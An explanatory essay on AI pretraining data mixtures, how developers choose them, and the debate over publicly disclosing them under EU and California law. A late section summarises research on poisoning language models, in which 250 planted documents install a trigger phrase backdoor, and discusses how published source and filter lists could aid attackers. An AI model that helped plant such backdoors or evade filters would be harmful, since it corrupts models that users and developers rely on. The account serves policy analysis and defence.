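# Should the public know, or help decide, what AI models are trained on?

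## What a pretraining data mixture is and who decides it

A pretraining data mixture is the set of sources on which a developer trains an AI model, together with the share of training that each source gets. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants. In this stage, the model learns from trillions of words, images or other items. For text, the model predicts the next piece of a passage, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, so that later predictions are slightly better. The passages come from web pages, books, computer code, scientific papers and other sources. The developer chooses which passages to include and which to repeat.

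The makers of the leading commercial models keep most of these choices secret. Authors and publishers want to know whether their work is in the data, and researchers want to study how the data affects the model. The companies reply that a mixture is valuable know-how and that publishing it would help competitors. The European Union and California now require developers to publish a training-data summary, which describes the data in general terms. Some people also want the public to help choose the data.

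### From web crawl to training run

Few developers describe the whole process. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes it for a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle.

The work starts with crawling, in which a program follows links across the web and saves the pages it reaches. For web text, Ai2 used 104 snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive of such pages, with 252.6 billion documents in all. For academic papers, it ran its own crawler, which collected 238 million PDF files. The crawler did not bypass paywalls, and it obeyed robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner lists the pages that crawlers should not visit.

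Most of this material never reaches a model. Filtering means removing documents before training because a rule or classifier marks them as low-quality, illegal, private or dangerous. Ai2's rules dropped web addresses on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, pages that were very short or very long, pages full of symbols, and pages that a language detector did not recognise as English. These rules removed 84.6% of the web documents. For the PDFs, the team also needed a privacy rule, and chose one based on whether documents of that type are meant for the public. The rule keeps a conference paper that gives its author's name and employer but removes a bank statement that contains the same details.

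The next step is deduplication, the removal of repeated text. Exact copies made up 67% of the web documents that survived filtering. Near-copies, such as one article on several sites with different headers, made up 23% of the rest. A further step cut long repeated passages, leaving 9.7 billion web documents.

Ai2 then sorted the web pages into 24 topics and scored each page for quality. It trained its scoring program to give higher scores to text that resembles chatbot conversations, instruction-and-answer pairs and plain-language explanations from an online forum. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), the report on Meta's first model of that name, describes a classifier that kept only pages resembling those Wikipedia cites as references. Both standards are defensible, but they would keep different pages, and a reader could not tell from a summary that mentions only "quality filtering"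 which one a developer had used.

### Weights and passes

The developer now has a pool of clean text, measured in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. It then sets the mixture weights. A source's weight is its share of all the tokens used in training. Upweighting a source means giving it a larger share of training than its share of the available data.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose that training will use 10 trillion tokens, and that the developer has 20 trillion tokens of web text, 1 trillion of code and 20 billion of encyclopedias. It chooses weights of 80%, 19% and 1%. The number of passes over each source is then:

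passes = weight × training tokens ÷ available tokens

| Source (illustrative) | Available tokens | Weight | Tokens used in training | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 20 trillion | 80% | 8 trillion | 0.4 |
| Code | 1 trillion | 19% | 1.9 trillion | 1.9 |
| Encyclopedias | 20 billion | 1% | 100 billion | 5 |

Training goes through the encyclopedias five times and covers less than half of the web text. Encyclopedias make up about 0.1% of the available tokens, so even a weight of 1% increases their share roughly tenfold. A list of sources without weights would not show these differences.

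Repeating text brings rapidly diminishing returns after a handful of passes, so Ettinger and colleagues avoided repeating any source or topic more than about four to seven times. By the formula, the encyclopedias in the example could fill at most 1.4% of training at seven passes. Someone who wanted a small archive to count for much more would have to find more text of that kind, however much weight the developer was willing to give it.

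The real mixture for Olmo 3 has six sources. In the table, passes are the tokens used in training divided by the tokens available.

| Source (Olmo 3) | Available tokens | Tokens used in training | Weight | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.89% | 3.0 |
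| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.56% | 4.5 |
| Papers in LaTeX, a typesetting format | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.86% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% | 0.68 |

The table's figure of 0.55 passes for web pages is an average that hides large differences. The team discarded the pages with the lowest quality scores and repeated the highest-scoring ones up to seven times. Training used about 3.15 billion web documents, a third of the cleaned pool and roughly one in eighty of the documents in the original snapshots. The filters and the quality score therefore affected what was selected at least as much as the six weights did.

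Developers continue to choose data after this stage. Ai2 followed the main run with a shorter one of 100 billion tokens, which it calls midtraining. Much of that text was synthetic, meaning other AI models had written it. It included mathematics problems, worked chains of reasoning and quiz questions made from Reddit posts. Then came post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant with particular behaviour. The model learns from example answers and from pairs of better and worse answers, and then by trial and error on tasks with a reward for success. A disclosure rule that covered only the six sources above would leave out the data used in midtraining and post-training.

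Pretraining is hard to redo. For the largest Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters, it took about 47 of the 56 days of training on 1,024 specialised chips, and all 56 days would have cost $2.75 million at market rates. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), a bug in a filter left some test questions in the training data for GPT-3, a larger model, and OpenAI could not afford to train it again. Objections to the data are therefore most useful before pretraining begins, which is also when outsiders know least about the data.

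### Who sets the weights

In the published accounts, the developer's own researchers set the weights by judgement, experiment or both. OpenAI's researchers sampled more often from datasets they "view as higher-quality". *Scaling Language Models* (2021) describes how researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, chose the weights for their model Gopher. They fixed Wikipedia at 2% by hand. They also fixed code at 3%, because they wanted the model to learn mainly from ordinary text with some exposure to code. They then tried seven combinations of the other sources and kept one that did well on all four of their language tests.

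Ai2 used software for more of the work, running many small trial models to estimate which mixture would score best. People still used their judgement to choose the tests for scoring each mixture. When the team switched to tests that stressed coding, or mathematics, or factual questions, the software's recommended mixture changed.

Other people had shaped the mixture before the team began. Site owners who block crawlers are using an opt-out, a signal that refuses the use of their material for training. Common Crawl decides which pages to save. Builders of earlier datasets also affect what is available. Touvron and colleagues mostly reused sources that had already been used to train other language models, and the LaTeX papers in Olmo 3 came from a dataset that had taken them from an older one, with none later than April 2023. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*,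 points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run their own crawlers, and that nobody outside the companies knows how these rank the pages they might collect. Research on crawlers in general has found that such rankings can favour older, well-linked, English-language institutional sites.

### From published tables to general descriptions

For a few years, large companies published their data mixture weights though no law required it. The GPT-3 report lists five sources with the weight of each and the number of training passes over it: 60% filtered Common Crawl at 0.44 passes, 22% a collection of web pages called WebText2, 8% each for two sets of books, and 3% Wikipedia at 3.4 passes. Microsoft and Nvidia printed a similar table in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022). Meta did the same for the original LLaMA of February 2023, with 67% Common Crawl, 15% a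 cleaned version of the same archive, and 4.5% each for code, Wikipedia and books.

These tables had gaps. OpenAI described its two sets of books only as "internet-based books corpora", so readers could see how heavily each set was weighted but not which books it contained. Touvron and colleagues complained that most existing models relied on private or undocumented data, and quoted the label "Books – 2TB" as an example. Their own table named Books3, a collection within a public dataset called the Pile.

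Still, the tables allow comparisons that people outside the companies can't make for later commercial models. Wikipedia had a weight of 3% in GPT-3 and 4.5% in LLaMA, but 0.04% (with Wikibooks) in Olmo 3. Much of that drop is due to the larger amount of training data. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens and Olmo 3 on almost 6 trillion, and a 3% weight in Olmo 3 would have meant going through the same articles about 48 times.

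Large developers began disclosing less within weeks of LLaMA. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) mentions publicly available data and data licensed from third parties, but withholds how the dataset was built, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. In July, Meta's model card in *Llama 2* (2023) described 2 trillion tokens "from publicly available sources", excluding Meta's user data, but had no table of the sources' weights. Orr adds that copyright suits reward developers for being vague, a motive neither company gave. Some smaller developers kept publishing these details. Stability AI's *Stable LM 2 1.6B Technical Report* (2024) lists its data sources and their weights, and remarks that reports on comparable models often leave them out.

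The fullest measure of what companies currently disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores them on 100 indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies. The average was 40 points, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Twenty indicators concern data. One is for disclosing the composition of the data by domain, which comes closest to disclosing the mixture, and several are for disclosing the five largest sources of a given kind. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about.

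The fall from 58 to 40 overstates the decline in transparency. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's home page, notes that the team changed the indicators and made several of them harder to meet. The 2025 edition also added companies that scored poorly. Yet these changes do not easily account for how low the score is, and some companies did stop publishing information they had previously published. Newer models have since replaced the ones scored, which included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, but Orr still relied on this edition in late October 2026.

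A model that anyone can download is not necessarily open about its data. "Open weights" refers to the model's parameters, not to mixture weights. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all released parameters for their models in the index, yet they averaged 30 points. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases and finds none with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Outside those sixteen, Mozilla mentions a Swiss public consortium that released its data and training code. Ai2 also continues to release its data, and its *Introducing Olmicro*, posted on 30 November 2026, presents five models with their training data, code and intermediate versions. The largest has 2.7 billion parameters, so these releases show that full disclosure is feasible for a research institute, but not what a frontier company would lose by it.

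### What is disclosed, to whom, and who decides

"Disclosure" can mean very different things. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five levels of disclosure and matches each aim of transparency policy to the lowest level that would serve it.

| Level | What the developer provides | An aim that needs at least this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Dataset information | Sources, size, cleaning steps, presence of personal or copyrighted material | Choosing products whose makers avoid personal data |
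| 1b. Supply-chain information | Origin of the data, licences, vendors, pay of data workers | Checking for forced or child labour |
| 2a. Membership access | A yes or no on whether a given document is in the data | Learning whether one's own work or name is there |
| 2b. Subset access | A portion or sample of the data | Judging how well the data represents a population |
| 2c. Full access | The entire dataset | The same judgement, without relying on a sample |

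A longer description at a low level of disclosure does not substitute for disclosure at a higher level. A novelist who wants to know whether a particular book is in the data cannot find out from a statement that the data includes copyrighted works. She needs an answer to a membership query, which asks whether a given document is in the data. Shen and colleagues found no current policy that requires developers to answer such queries. These queries are also difficult to answer because documents overlap. For example, the data may not include a novel's file but may still contain long quotations from it in other documents.

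Mixture weights fit best at level 1a, although Shen and colleagues do not list them among their examples. Full access may not reveal the weights, because a set of files does not show how often each one was used in training. Ai2 addresses this by releasing both the pool of available text and the mix it drew from that pool. The scheme has no separate level for itemised disclosure, which is a list of the individual works or documents used in training. Such a list would let readers look up a work without receiving its text.

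Disclosures are also hard to check. A model can learn from a text without ever reproducing it, so questioning the finished model will not establish what was in the data, let alone whether the people in it consented. Even when a developer gives a yes or no answer about whether the dataset contains a particular text, outsiders have to trust that answer unless someone can inspect the dataset.

Under restricted disclosure, a developer shows data only to a regulator, auditor, court or vetted researcher, not to the public. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI promised to give further technical details to third parties who could advise on weighing competition and safety against scientific openness. Any of the five levels could be disclosed to either audience, and a sensible rule might have developers publish the mixture weights but show the documents only to an auditor.

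Neither kind of disclosure gives people outside the developer a say in how data is collected, selected or used. Arrangements that do are called participatory data governance, and they could in principle operate without public disclosure. For example, a panel could examine a mixture in confidence and ask for changes. Orr's main objection to current laws is that a list of contents gives little insight into why the developer included something or how anyone could contest it. Ettinger and colleagues answer part of that objection by publishing their reasons and experiments along with the data. They also publish a smaller sample of 150 billion tokens on which others can test different weights, though Ai2 chose the weights for Olmo 3 itself.

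## The case for requiring public disclosure

Supporters of public disclosure usually argue that particular people need to know what went into a model in order to enforce a right or make a decision. The European Union's AI Act rests on the same idea. It requires developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and work inside many products, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of each model's training content. According to the preamble, the summary is meant to help "parties with legitimate interests, including copyright holders" enforce their rights. *Sufficiently detailed?* (Warso, Gahntz and Keller, 2024), a policy brief from the think tank Open Future and the Mozilla Foundation, argues that those parties also include people whose personal data is in the training set, researchers, victims of discrimination, smaller AI companies and consumers.

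### Who needs to know, and how much

The Act explicitly mentions copyright holders because organisations of authors and other rights holders pressed for the rule. EU copyright law lets companies copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to the works and the rights holders have not opted out. Warso and colleagues read the AI Act as applying those conditions to the training of generative models. An author who does not know whether a developer used her novel cannot check whether it met either condition, so she can do little to enforce her right to refuse.

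A newspaper could learn much of what it needs from a list of web domains by checking for its own. A novelist would need the developer to tell her whether her book was used or to publish an itemised list of works, unless the developer names a public dataset that she can search. Shen and colleagues add that knowing her book was used would not protect her where the law permits that use.

Privacy law raises a similar problem. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people in the EU the right to see the personal data a company holds about them and to have it corrected or deleted. Some AI developers have claimed that they cannot specify what personal data their training sets contain. Warso and colleagues answer that European data protection authorities do not accept technical impossibility as an excuse, and that researchers have already built search indexes that can find names, addresses and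 phone numbers in large training sets. They also reject the defence that a model does no harm as long as it never repeats the data. Under the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, merely storing information about someone's private life interferes with the right to privacy, although that law directly binds only states, not companies.

Here too, a membership query would answer the person's question, whereas publishing the whole dataset would expose everyone in it. Even the query needs limits, because a stranger could use it to find out whether someone had posted on a forum about an illness.

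Companies that buy a model or build on one want to know where it is likely to fail, but this can be hard to find out. In a letter to the US health department, the California Department of Justice (2026) described the findings of an inquiry into hospitals' decision-making software that it began in 2022. Hospitals relied on vendors' assurances that their tools were unbiased and generally could not see how the vendors had modelled the data. Many of these tools are far narrower than a chatbot, but buyers of either are in much the same position.

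Fairly general dataset information would help a business of this kind. A firm planning to answer customers in Polish would want to know how much of the training text was Polish and its cutoff date. But a gap in the data does not always lead to a gap in the model's abilities. Shen and colleagues point out that a developer can give more weight to an under-represented group, and that a representative dataset does not guarantee an unbiased model. The firm would still have to test the model, but it would have a better idea of what to test.

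Researchers need the most disclosure. To trace a model's failures to their causes and repeat the developer's experiments, they need the documents and the weights. *AI Data Transparency Remarks for NAIAC Panel*, from Hugging Face, which hosts many open models and datasets, treats documentation, statistical measurements and direct access as useful for different questions. *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) gives the strongest example. Researchers found child sexual abuse material in a widely used dataset behind one of the first popular image generators, and the public learned of it only because outsiders could inspect the dataset. Whitmer and Rashkovich, lawyers at a non-profit that filed a brief defending California's disclosure law, offer this as a reason for such laws. It is a better argument for access to the data, because a developer that did not know the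 images were there could not have mentioned them in a summary.

The last interest belongs to everyone who uses these models or lives among people who do. Whitmer and Rashkovich argue that the public has a right to basic information about any product that can affect millions of lives, and they compare California's summary to an ingredient label. Warso and colleagues say, on cultural grounds, that people should be able to judge whether a system favours one group's language, religion or region over another's. People can make this claim without showing a personal injury, and meeting it does not require access to any document. Disclosing the mixture weights, the largest sources, and the languages and dates of the text would do much to satisfy it.

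*An AI Transparency Act for Canada* (Geist, 2026), a law professor's submission to a government consultation, links low public trust in AI to a lack of transparency and recommends a transparency law that would cover the works in training data. Disclosure might not raise trust, because people may dislike what they learn. But an accurate account of a model's sources would still be useful to someone who trusted the model less after reading it.

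### The Open Future and Mozilla blueprint

Warso and colleagues attached a blueprint to their brief, hoping to influence the template that the European Commission's AI Office was then preparing. Many others also sought to influence the office, whose consultation on general-purpose models drew more than 430 responses, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The table gives the blueprint's main items. The readers listed in the second column come largely from Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024), a later defence of the proposal.

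| What the developer would publish | Who could use it |
|---|---|
| Total size, and each dataset's name, owner, purpose and percentage of the training data | Researchers; rights holders who know a dataset's contents |
| For web data, how the crawler selected links, and a weighted list of the top 5% or 100,000 domains for each type of data | Publishers and other site owners |
| For licensed data, the source and whether the deal is exclusive | Start-ups looking for data to license |
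| For user data, the products it came from | Users of a company's social media or email service |
| Shares by language, region and similar categories | Groups that work against discrimination |
| Opt-out policies, anonymisation, and filters with the motives for them | Publishers, privacy advocates, researchers |

The percentage for each dataset is close to a mixture weight, but a developer could calculate it from file sizes and ignore how often training repeated the files. A separate item on sampling methods, including over-sampling, would provide most of the missing information.

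The domain list is the blueprint's most practical idea. Hugging Face's *EU Training Data Transparency*, an endorsement by one of the experts consulted on the blueprint, shows how much such a list reveals. The 20 largest domains in the web collection behind DeepMind's Gopher supplied 15% of its data. FineWeb, a public dataset from 2024, draws on about 4 million domains. The top 100 account for 5% of its pages, the top 1,000 for 13% and the top 10,000 for 28%. Readers can visit the listed sites and judge for themselves, so the developer doesn't have to guess what they will ask.

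By the same figures, a list of the top 10,000 domains would leave out the sources of 72% of FineWeb's pages. A list of 100,000 would cover more pages but still name only one domain in forty, and the owners of small sites would mostly learn nothing about their own pages. The blueprint of June 2024 also gives no one the right to ask whether particular material is in the training data, despite the brief's argument that search indexes make such questions feasible to answer. Open Future and Mozilla revised the blueprint that September after further comments from experts. The original version would serve newspapers, researchers and the general public considerably better than the novelist or the person worried about her own data.

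### The reply to the trade-secret objection

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, has argued that the summary must safeguard developers' trade secrets "at all costs". Open Future, writing with Mozilla, replied with a two-step argument based on the EU's Trade Secrets Directive.

The first is to ask whether the information is a trade secret. Under the directive, it must be secret and have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Developers easily meet the last condition, but it is less clear that they meet the other two. Pages from the open web are not secret, and neither are datasets or cleaning tools that anyone can download. A company's internal records may well be secret, but a summary of them might have no commercial value, since nobody could reconstruct the records from it. Open Future therefore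 wants companies to justify secrecy separately for each category of information.

If something qualifies, the second step is to weigh the developer's interest against the public's. The directive allows EU and national laws that require companies to reveal trade secrets in the public interest, and its preamble says secrecy should not undermine fundamental rights.

The first step works well for the names of public datasets but poorly for mixture weights. The weights can be secret even when all the datasets are publicly available, and Ai2 ran many small trial models to choose its own. Open Future doubts that a competitor could gain much from high-level information about composition without more context. But it also recommends disclosure because start-ups would learn which sources are worth licensing. Start-ups are competitors, so that information probably does have commercial value. The case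 for disclosing commercially valuable information has to rest on the second step, and a supporter must show that authors, users and researchers would gain enough to justify the developer's loss.

### What food labels suggest

Shen and colleagues question how much disclosure would help, though they favour accountability and credit academic campaigners with putting data disclosure into law. Those campaigners often took nutrition labels as their model, and Shen and colleagues looked at how such labels have worked in the United States. They identify three gaps between formal disclosure and its aims.

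A disclosure law has a specification gap when what it makes companies publish doesn't match the law's purpose. California's law shows how this can happen. A state assembly committee supported the bill because people needed to know about training data to make informed purchases, and a labour federation supported it because employers might use AI to judge workers. After industry groups objected that the bill was vague and threatened trade secrets, legislators changed "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary" and let developers give ranges instead of numbers. These changes removed much of the information that might have served the bill's aims, which stayed the same.

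Disclosure rules go unenforced when nobody checks what companies disclose. In random samples in 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture nonetheless stopped using random samples to check labels, and from 1998 to 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading ones. Federal law gives consumers no right to sue, but it does let competitors sue, as the juice maker POM Wonderful did over a Coca-Cola drink advertised as pomegranate juice.

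These figures are old, and Shen and colleagues take them from a 2015 article by the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling. They are evidence about weak enforcement more than about labels, and Mexico appears to be stricter. If anything, enforcement would be harder for AI, because an inspector can measure the vitamins in a carton of juice but can't measure a chatbot's training data by buying access to it. California's law also doesn't assign enforcement to a particular agency, and the likely penalty is at most $2,500 per violation. A developer that describes its data candidly may attract a copyright suit for far more than that, so a rational company might prefer to risk the penalty.

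The last problem Shen and colleagues describe is that accurate disclosures may change nothing, which they call the impact gap. The roughly 50 different forms that US home buyers face have not stopped predatory lending. After the United States required labels to declare sesame as an allergen, more foods listed it, because over-reporting was less risky for producers than leaving it out. Google's statement under the California law is somewhat similar. It says that datasets "may include" copyrighted material, which is safe to say of almost any large collection. Consumers also need an alternative to switch to, and there may be no good news-writing model trained without copyrighted text.

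The blueprint partly solves the specification problem because it starts from particular readers and works back to what they need. For enforcement, Shen and colleagues recommend an adequately funded lead agency, proportionate penalties, and a common format on a single website. They also advise against requiring statements that nobody can verify. The EU has a template and a regulator that can impose fines, and outsiders have begun to help. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) assesses the summaries that developers have published. Outside assessors can catch omissions and evasive answers, but they need access to the data to catch false ones, so even a fully public summary may need a confidential audit.

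Supporters of disclosure reply that critics who doubt its impact have been looking at the wrong readers. Since January 2025, federally certified US health software has had to show users 31 facts about any predictive tool it offers, including the data behind it. The health department's technology office, known as ONC, proposed dropping the requirement, partly because there was no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened any of this information. ONC dropped it in October 2026, effective 28 December. In the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC describes its changes as a way to reduce burdens on developers. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports the savings the government expects from the whole package.

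Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary written for hospitals, concedes that few clinicians read the labels at the bedside. But most of the public comments opposed the repeal, and some explained that the labels were for the teams that buy software and oversee its safety. The California Department of Justice cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated AI transparency important. The survey shows demand among people who had joined a group devoted to the subject, but does not show that a label ever changed a purchase.

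Still, one person in a purchasing department who understands the label can protect many patients who never see it. Shen and colleagues similarly argue that training data disclosures should be written for journalists, academics and non-profits who can interpret them for others. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) also recommend that companies decide what to publish by asking who will read it and what decision it might inform.

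### Publishing the reasons

Orr objects that even a complete and accurate list of contents presents a dataset as a finished object, when somebody could have built it differently at nearly every step. In *The social construction of datasets*, an interview study by Orr and Crawford, dataset creators described limited resources, shortcuts in gathering data and judging its quality, and mixed feelings about who was accountable for the result. Documentation written afterwards tends to turn all this into an orderly account, so readers cannot tell which decisions were close, or even that a decision was made.

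An example in the California letter supports him. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that an algorithm many US hospitals and insurers used to find patients for intensive care programmes was far less likely to select Black patients. Its designers used the cost of past care as a stand-in for medical need, and Black patients tend to cost less because they have less access to care. A full inventory of the records might not have revealed the problem, but a sentence explaining why the designers chose cost would have exposed the mistaken assumption.

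Proposals that developers publish the reasons for their data choices are older than the current laws. Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues at Google (2020) complained that people reuse datasets with little idea of the deliberation behind them, and designed a framework for documenting that deliberation so that someone could be held accountable for the decisions. The Open Future and Mozilla blueprint includes a modest version of this, in which a developer would explain why each dataset was right for its purpose and describe its filters in enough detail for readers to understand why the developer chose them.

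A company can invent the reasons it discloses. The orderly account that Orr distrusts would be even easier to write if a regulator demanded one. Notes made during the work would be more credible than an explanation written for publication, especially if an auditor could compare the two. Reasons based on experiments are also easier to check. Other researchers can repeat the trials behind Ai2's mixture and dispute the choice of tests, but OpenAI's remark that it favoured datasets it viewed as higher-quality describes no experiment they could repeat.

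## The case for keeping data mixtures confidential

Publishing the experiments behind a data mixture would let outsiders check a developer's reasons for choosing it, but the experiments are expensive and companies do not want to give them away. OpenAI objected in its *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025) that a copyright rule then under discussion would leave developers "forced to disclose their most sensitive training details". Google (2025) said in the same consultation that "excessive transparency requirements" could hinder AI development.

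Both complaints leave room for some disclosure. According to the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), technology companies generally supported more transparency, provided that it stayed general and industry-led. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include some of the leading developers, offered a template in *AI Transparency* (2025). Companies would state the types of data they used and the main sources, and explain how they selected the data, as long as this did not compromise safety or trade secrets. Most of the dispute is therefore about more detailed kinds of disclosure, and each kind attracts different objections.

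| What the developer would publish | Objections that bear on it most |
|---|---|
| A general summary | The cost of preparing it; exposure to lawsuits |
| A list of sources or web domains | Attackers learn where to plant text; campaigners learn what to attack |
| Mixture weights | Rivals skip the search for a good mixture |
| Exact filter rules | People recover what the developer removed, or write text that gets past the filter |
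| A list of every work, or the data itself | The cost of compiling the list; harmful or private content in the data |

### What a rival could save

The law firm Goodwin, in *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), compares how a company selects and processes its data to a "secret recipe". A competitor can copy in a few minutes a recipe that took many experiments to find. A submission to the UK consultation, quoted by Press Gazette, warned that publishing such knowledge "would alter competitive dynamics between AI developers".

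Suppose a developer spends $5 million training 500 small trial models, at $10,000 each, and finds that its best mixture is 71% web text, 17% code and 12% books. If it publishes those percentages, a rival can skip the trials and save the $5 million. Disclosing only the three types of data would still leave the rival to run its own trials, because the rival would have used all three anyway.

Real searches follow the same pattern. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) points out that training a full-size model on every candidate mixture is not feasible. Developers therefore use small trial models, as Ai2 did for Olmo 3. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The team trained each small model on a different mixture, measured its errors on 52 tasks, and used the results to fit a formula that predicts the average error for any set of mixture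 weights. A solver then searched for the weights with the lowest predicted error, excluding any that would repeat a source too often. The number of trials grows with the number of data groups. Ai2 used three trials per group plus three more, or 75 for 24 groups and 195 for 64.

A good data mixture can be valuable. In a test with models of 1 billion parameters, a model trained on the best mixture needed only a third as many training steps to match one trained on data mixed in proportion to the size of each source. But a mixture is worth no more to a rival than it would cost to find an equally good one, and that cost is falling. An earlier method, RegMix, used 512 trial models. *RegMix-D* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) got better results with 128 by learning from the whole course of each trial as well as its final score. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) describes a cheaper substitute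 for trial runs, which blends the parameters of models the developer already has.

The published costs are also modest. Chen and colleagues put the older practice of tuning by hand, or trying many combinations, at "possibly thousands of GPU hours", where a GPU hour is one specialised chip working for an hour. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume a price of $1.50 to $3 an hour, so 5,000 hours would cost at most $15,000. A frontier company presumably runs more and larger trials, but these figures are far below the $5 million in the example.

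The value of published weights to a rival also depends on how well they suit the rival's data. Chen and colleagues found that the best mixture changed significantly once they took account of how much text each source could supply. A company with half as much code could not simply copy the weight for code. But another of their experiments supports the companies' case. As the collection of datasets changed, the team kept the old proportions among the unaffected sources and ran new trials only for the rest. This saved 74% of the trials and kept 95% of the improvement. A rival with similar data could probably use published weights as a starting point in the same way.

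Company accounts give some support to the broader claim that followers can save most of the cost of research. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only 9.6% of this went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. A competitor that knew what worked could avoid much of this spending, although the search for a data mixture accounts for only part of it. If followers did save so much, final runs should make up a larger share of their spending. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax but 12.3% at Z.ai, both smaller Chinese companies, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

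Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that copying innovations probably cannot make up for having a tenth of a competitor's computing power. The leading companies can copy their followers too, and a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might still need three months to train a model with it. Epoch AI expects training on the outputs of a rival's model to help more, perhaps narrowing the gap several-fold. A company can do that without knowing anything about the rival's data mixture.

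Even if publication did wipe out the first developer's $5 million advantage, others would gain. If ten companies each run the same search, they spend $50 million to learn roughly the same thing. Publishing the first result would save the other nine the expense, and competition would lead them to pass some of the saving on to customers. But each company might then wait for another to do the search.

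Patents deal with this danger by giving inventors who publish how an invention works the right to stop others from using it for a limited time, generally 20 years from the application. The owner of a trade secret publishes nothing and can keep the secret indefinitely, but has no claim against someone who works it out independently. A disclosure law requires companies to publish without giving them any exclusive right. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, notes that California can present disclosure as a condition of doing business in the state, with access to the market as what the company gets in return.

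That is a worse bargain than a patent, though the developer keeps its head start. The law could lengthen the head start by letting developers wait a year or two after a model's release before disclosing its mixture weights. Researchers could still use the figures, but many of the model's users would have switched to a newer model by then.

### Planting text in known sources

A list of sources could also help an attacker poison a model, which means planting text in its training data so that it learns something harmful. Most pretraining text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish, and the list would show the attacker which sites developers use.

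Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of a model's training data to poison it, which for a large model would mean an impractical amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, tested this by training 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they report that 100 planted documents were too few but 250 were enough to poison models of every size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the largest models, the 250 documents supplied 0.00016% of the training tokens.

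The flaw in these tests was a simple one that made the models produce gibberish whenever the input contained a particular phrase and otherwise left their behaviour normal. Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would survive realistic post-training, and in a separate experiment, further training on clean text weakened a similar flaw. The number might be different for more harmful behaviour, or for today's leading models, which have far more than 13 billion parameters.

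Anthropic says in its account of the study that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any text into the training data, more than producing enough of it. This is the best argument for secrecy, because a list of sources would make it easier to get text in.

Secrecy would do little to protect the obvious sources from attackers. Anyone would guess that a new language model has trained on Wikipedia, public code and a broad crawl of the web, and the published tables for earlier models support that guess. The UK Government notes that most major AI companies also publish details of their crawlers so that site owners can block them. Secrecy offers more protection to small, little-watched sources that an attacker would not think of. A disclosure rule could therefore let developers name their large sources and group the small ones.

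Timing also limits the danger, because a list of sources published with a finished model comes too late to help anyone poison that model. An attacker targeting the next model would have to guess that the developer will collect new text from the same places.

Hattingh points out that outsiders could also use the list to judge how exposed a model is to poisoning. Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to commit to the planted text first and the defender can then inspect both the dataset and the model. But only people with access to the data have that advantage. Outside researchers with only a list of sources could say where to look, but would depend on the developer to inspect the data.

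### Exact filter rules

Some filters remove dangerous material, such as instructions for making weapons. A developer reveals little by saying that it has such a filter, but publishing the exact rule could help people find that material. A list of blocked sites would direct them to the material the developer considered most dangerous, and a classifier, published with the score at which it rejects a page, could help them find more. If the model's parameters were available for download, they could then train the model on the material that had been filtered out. Spammers could also use a published quality rule to write pages that pass it.

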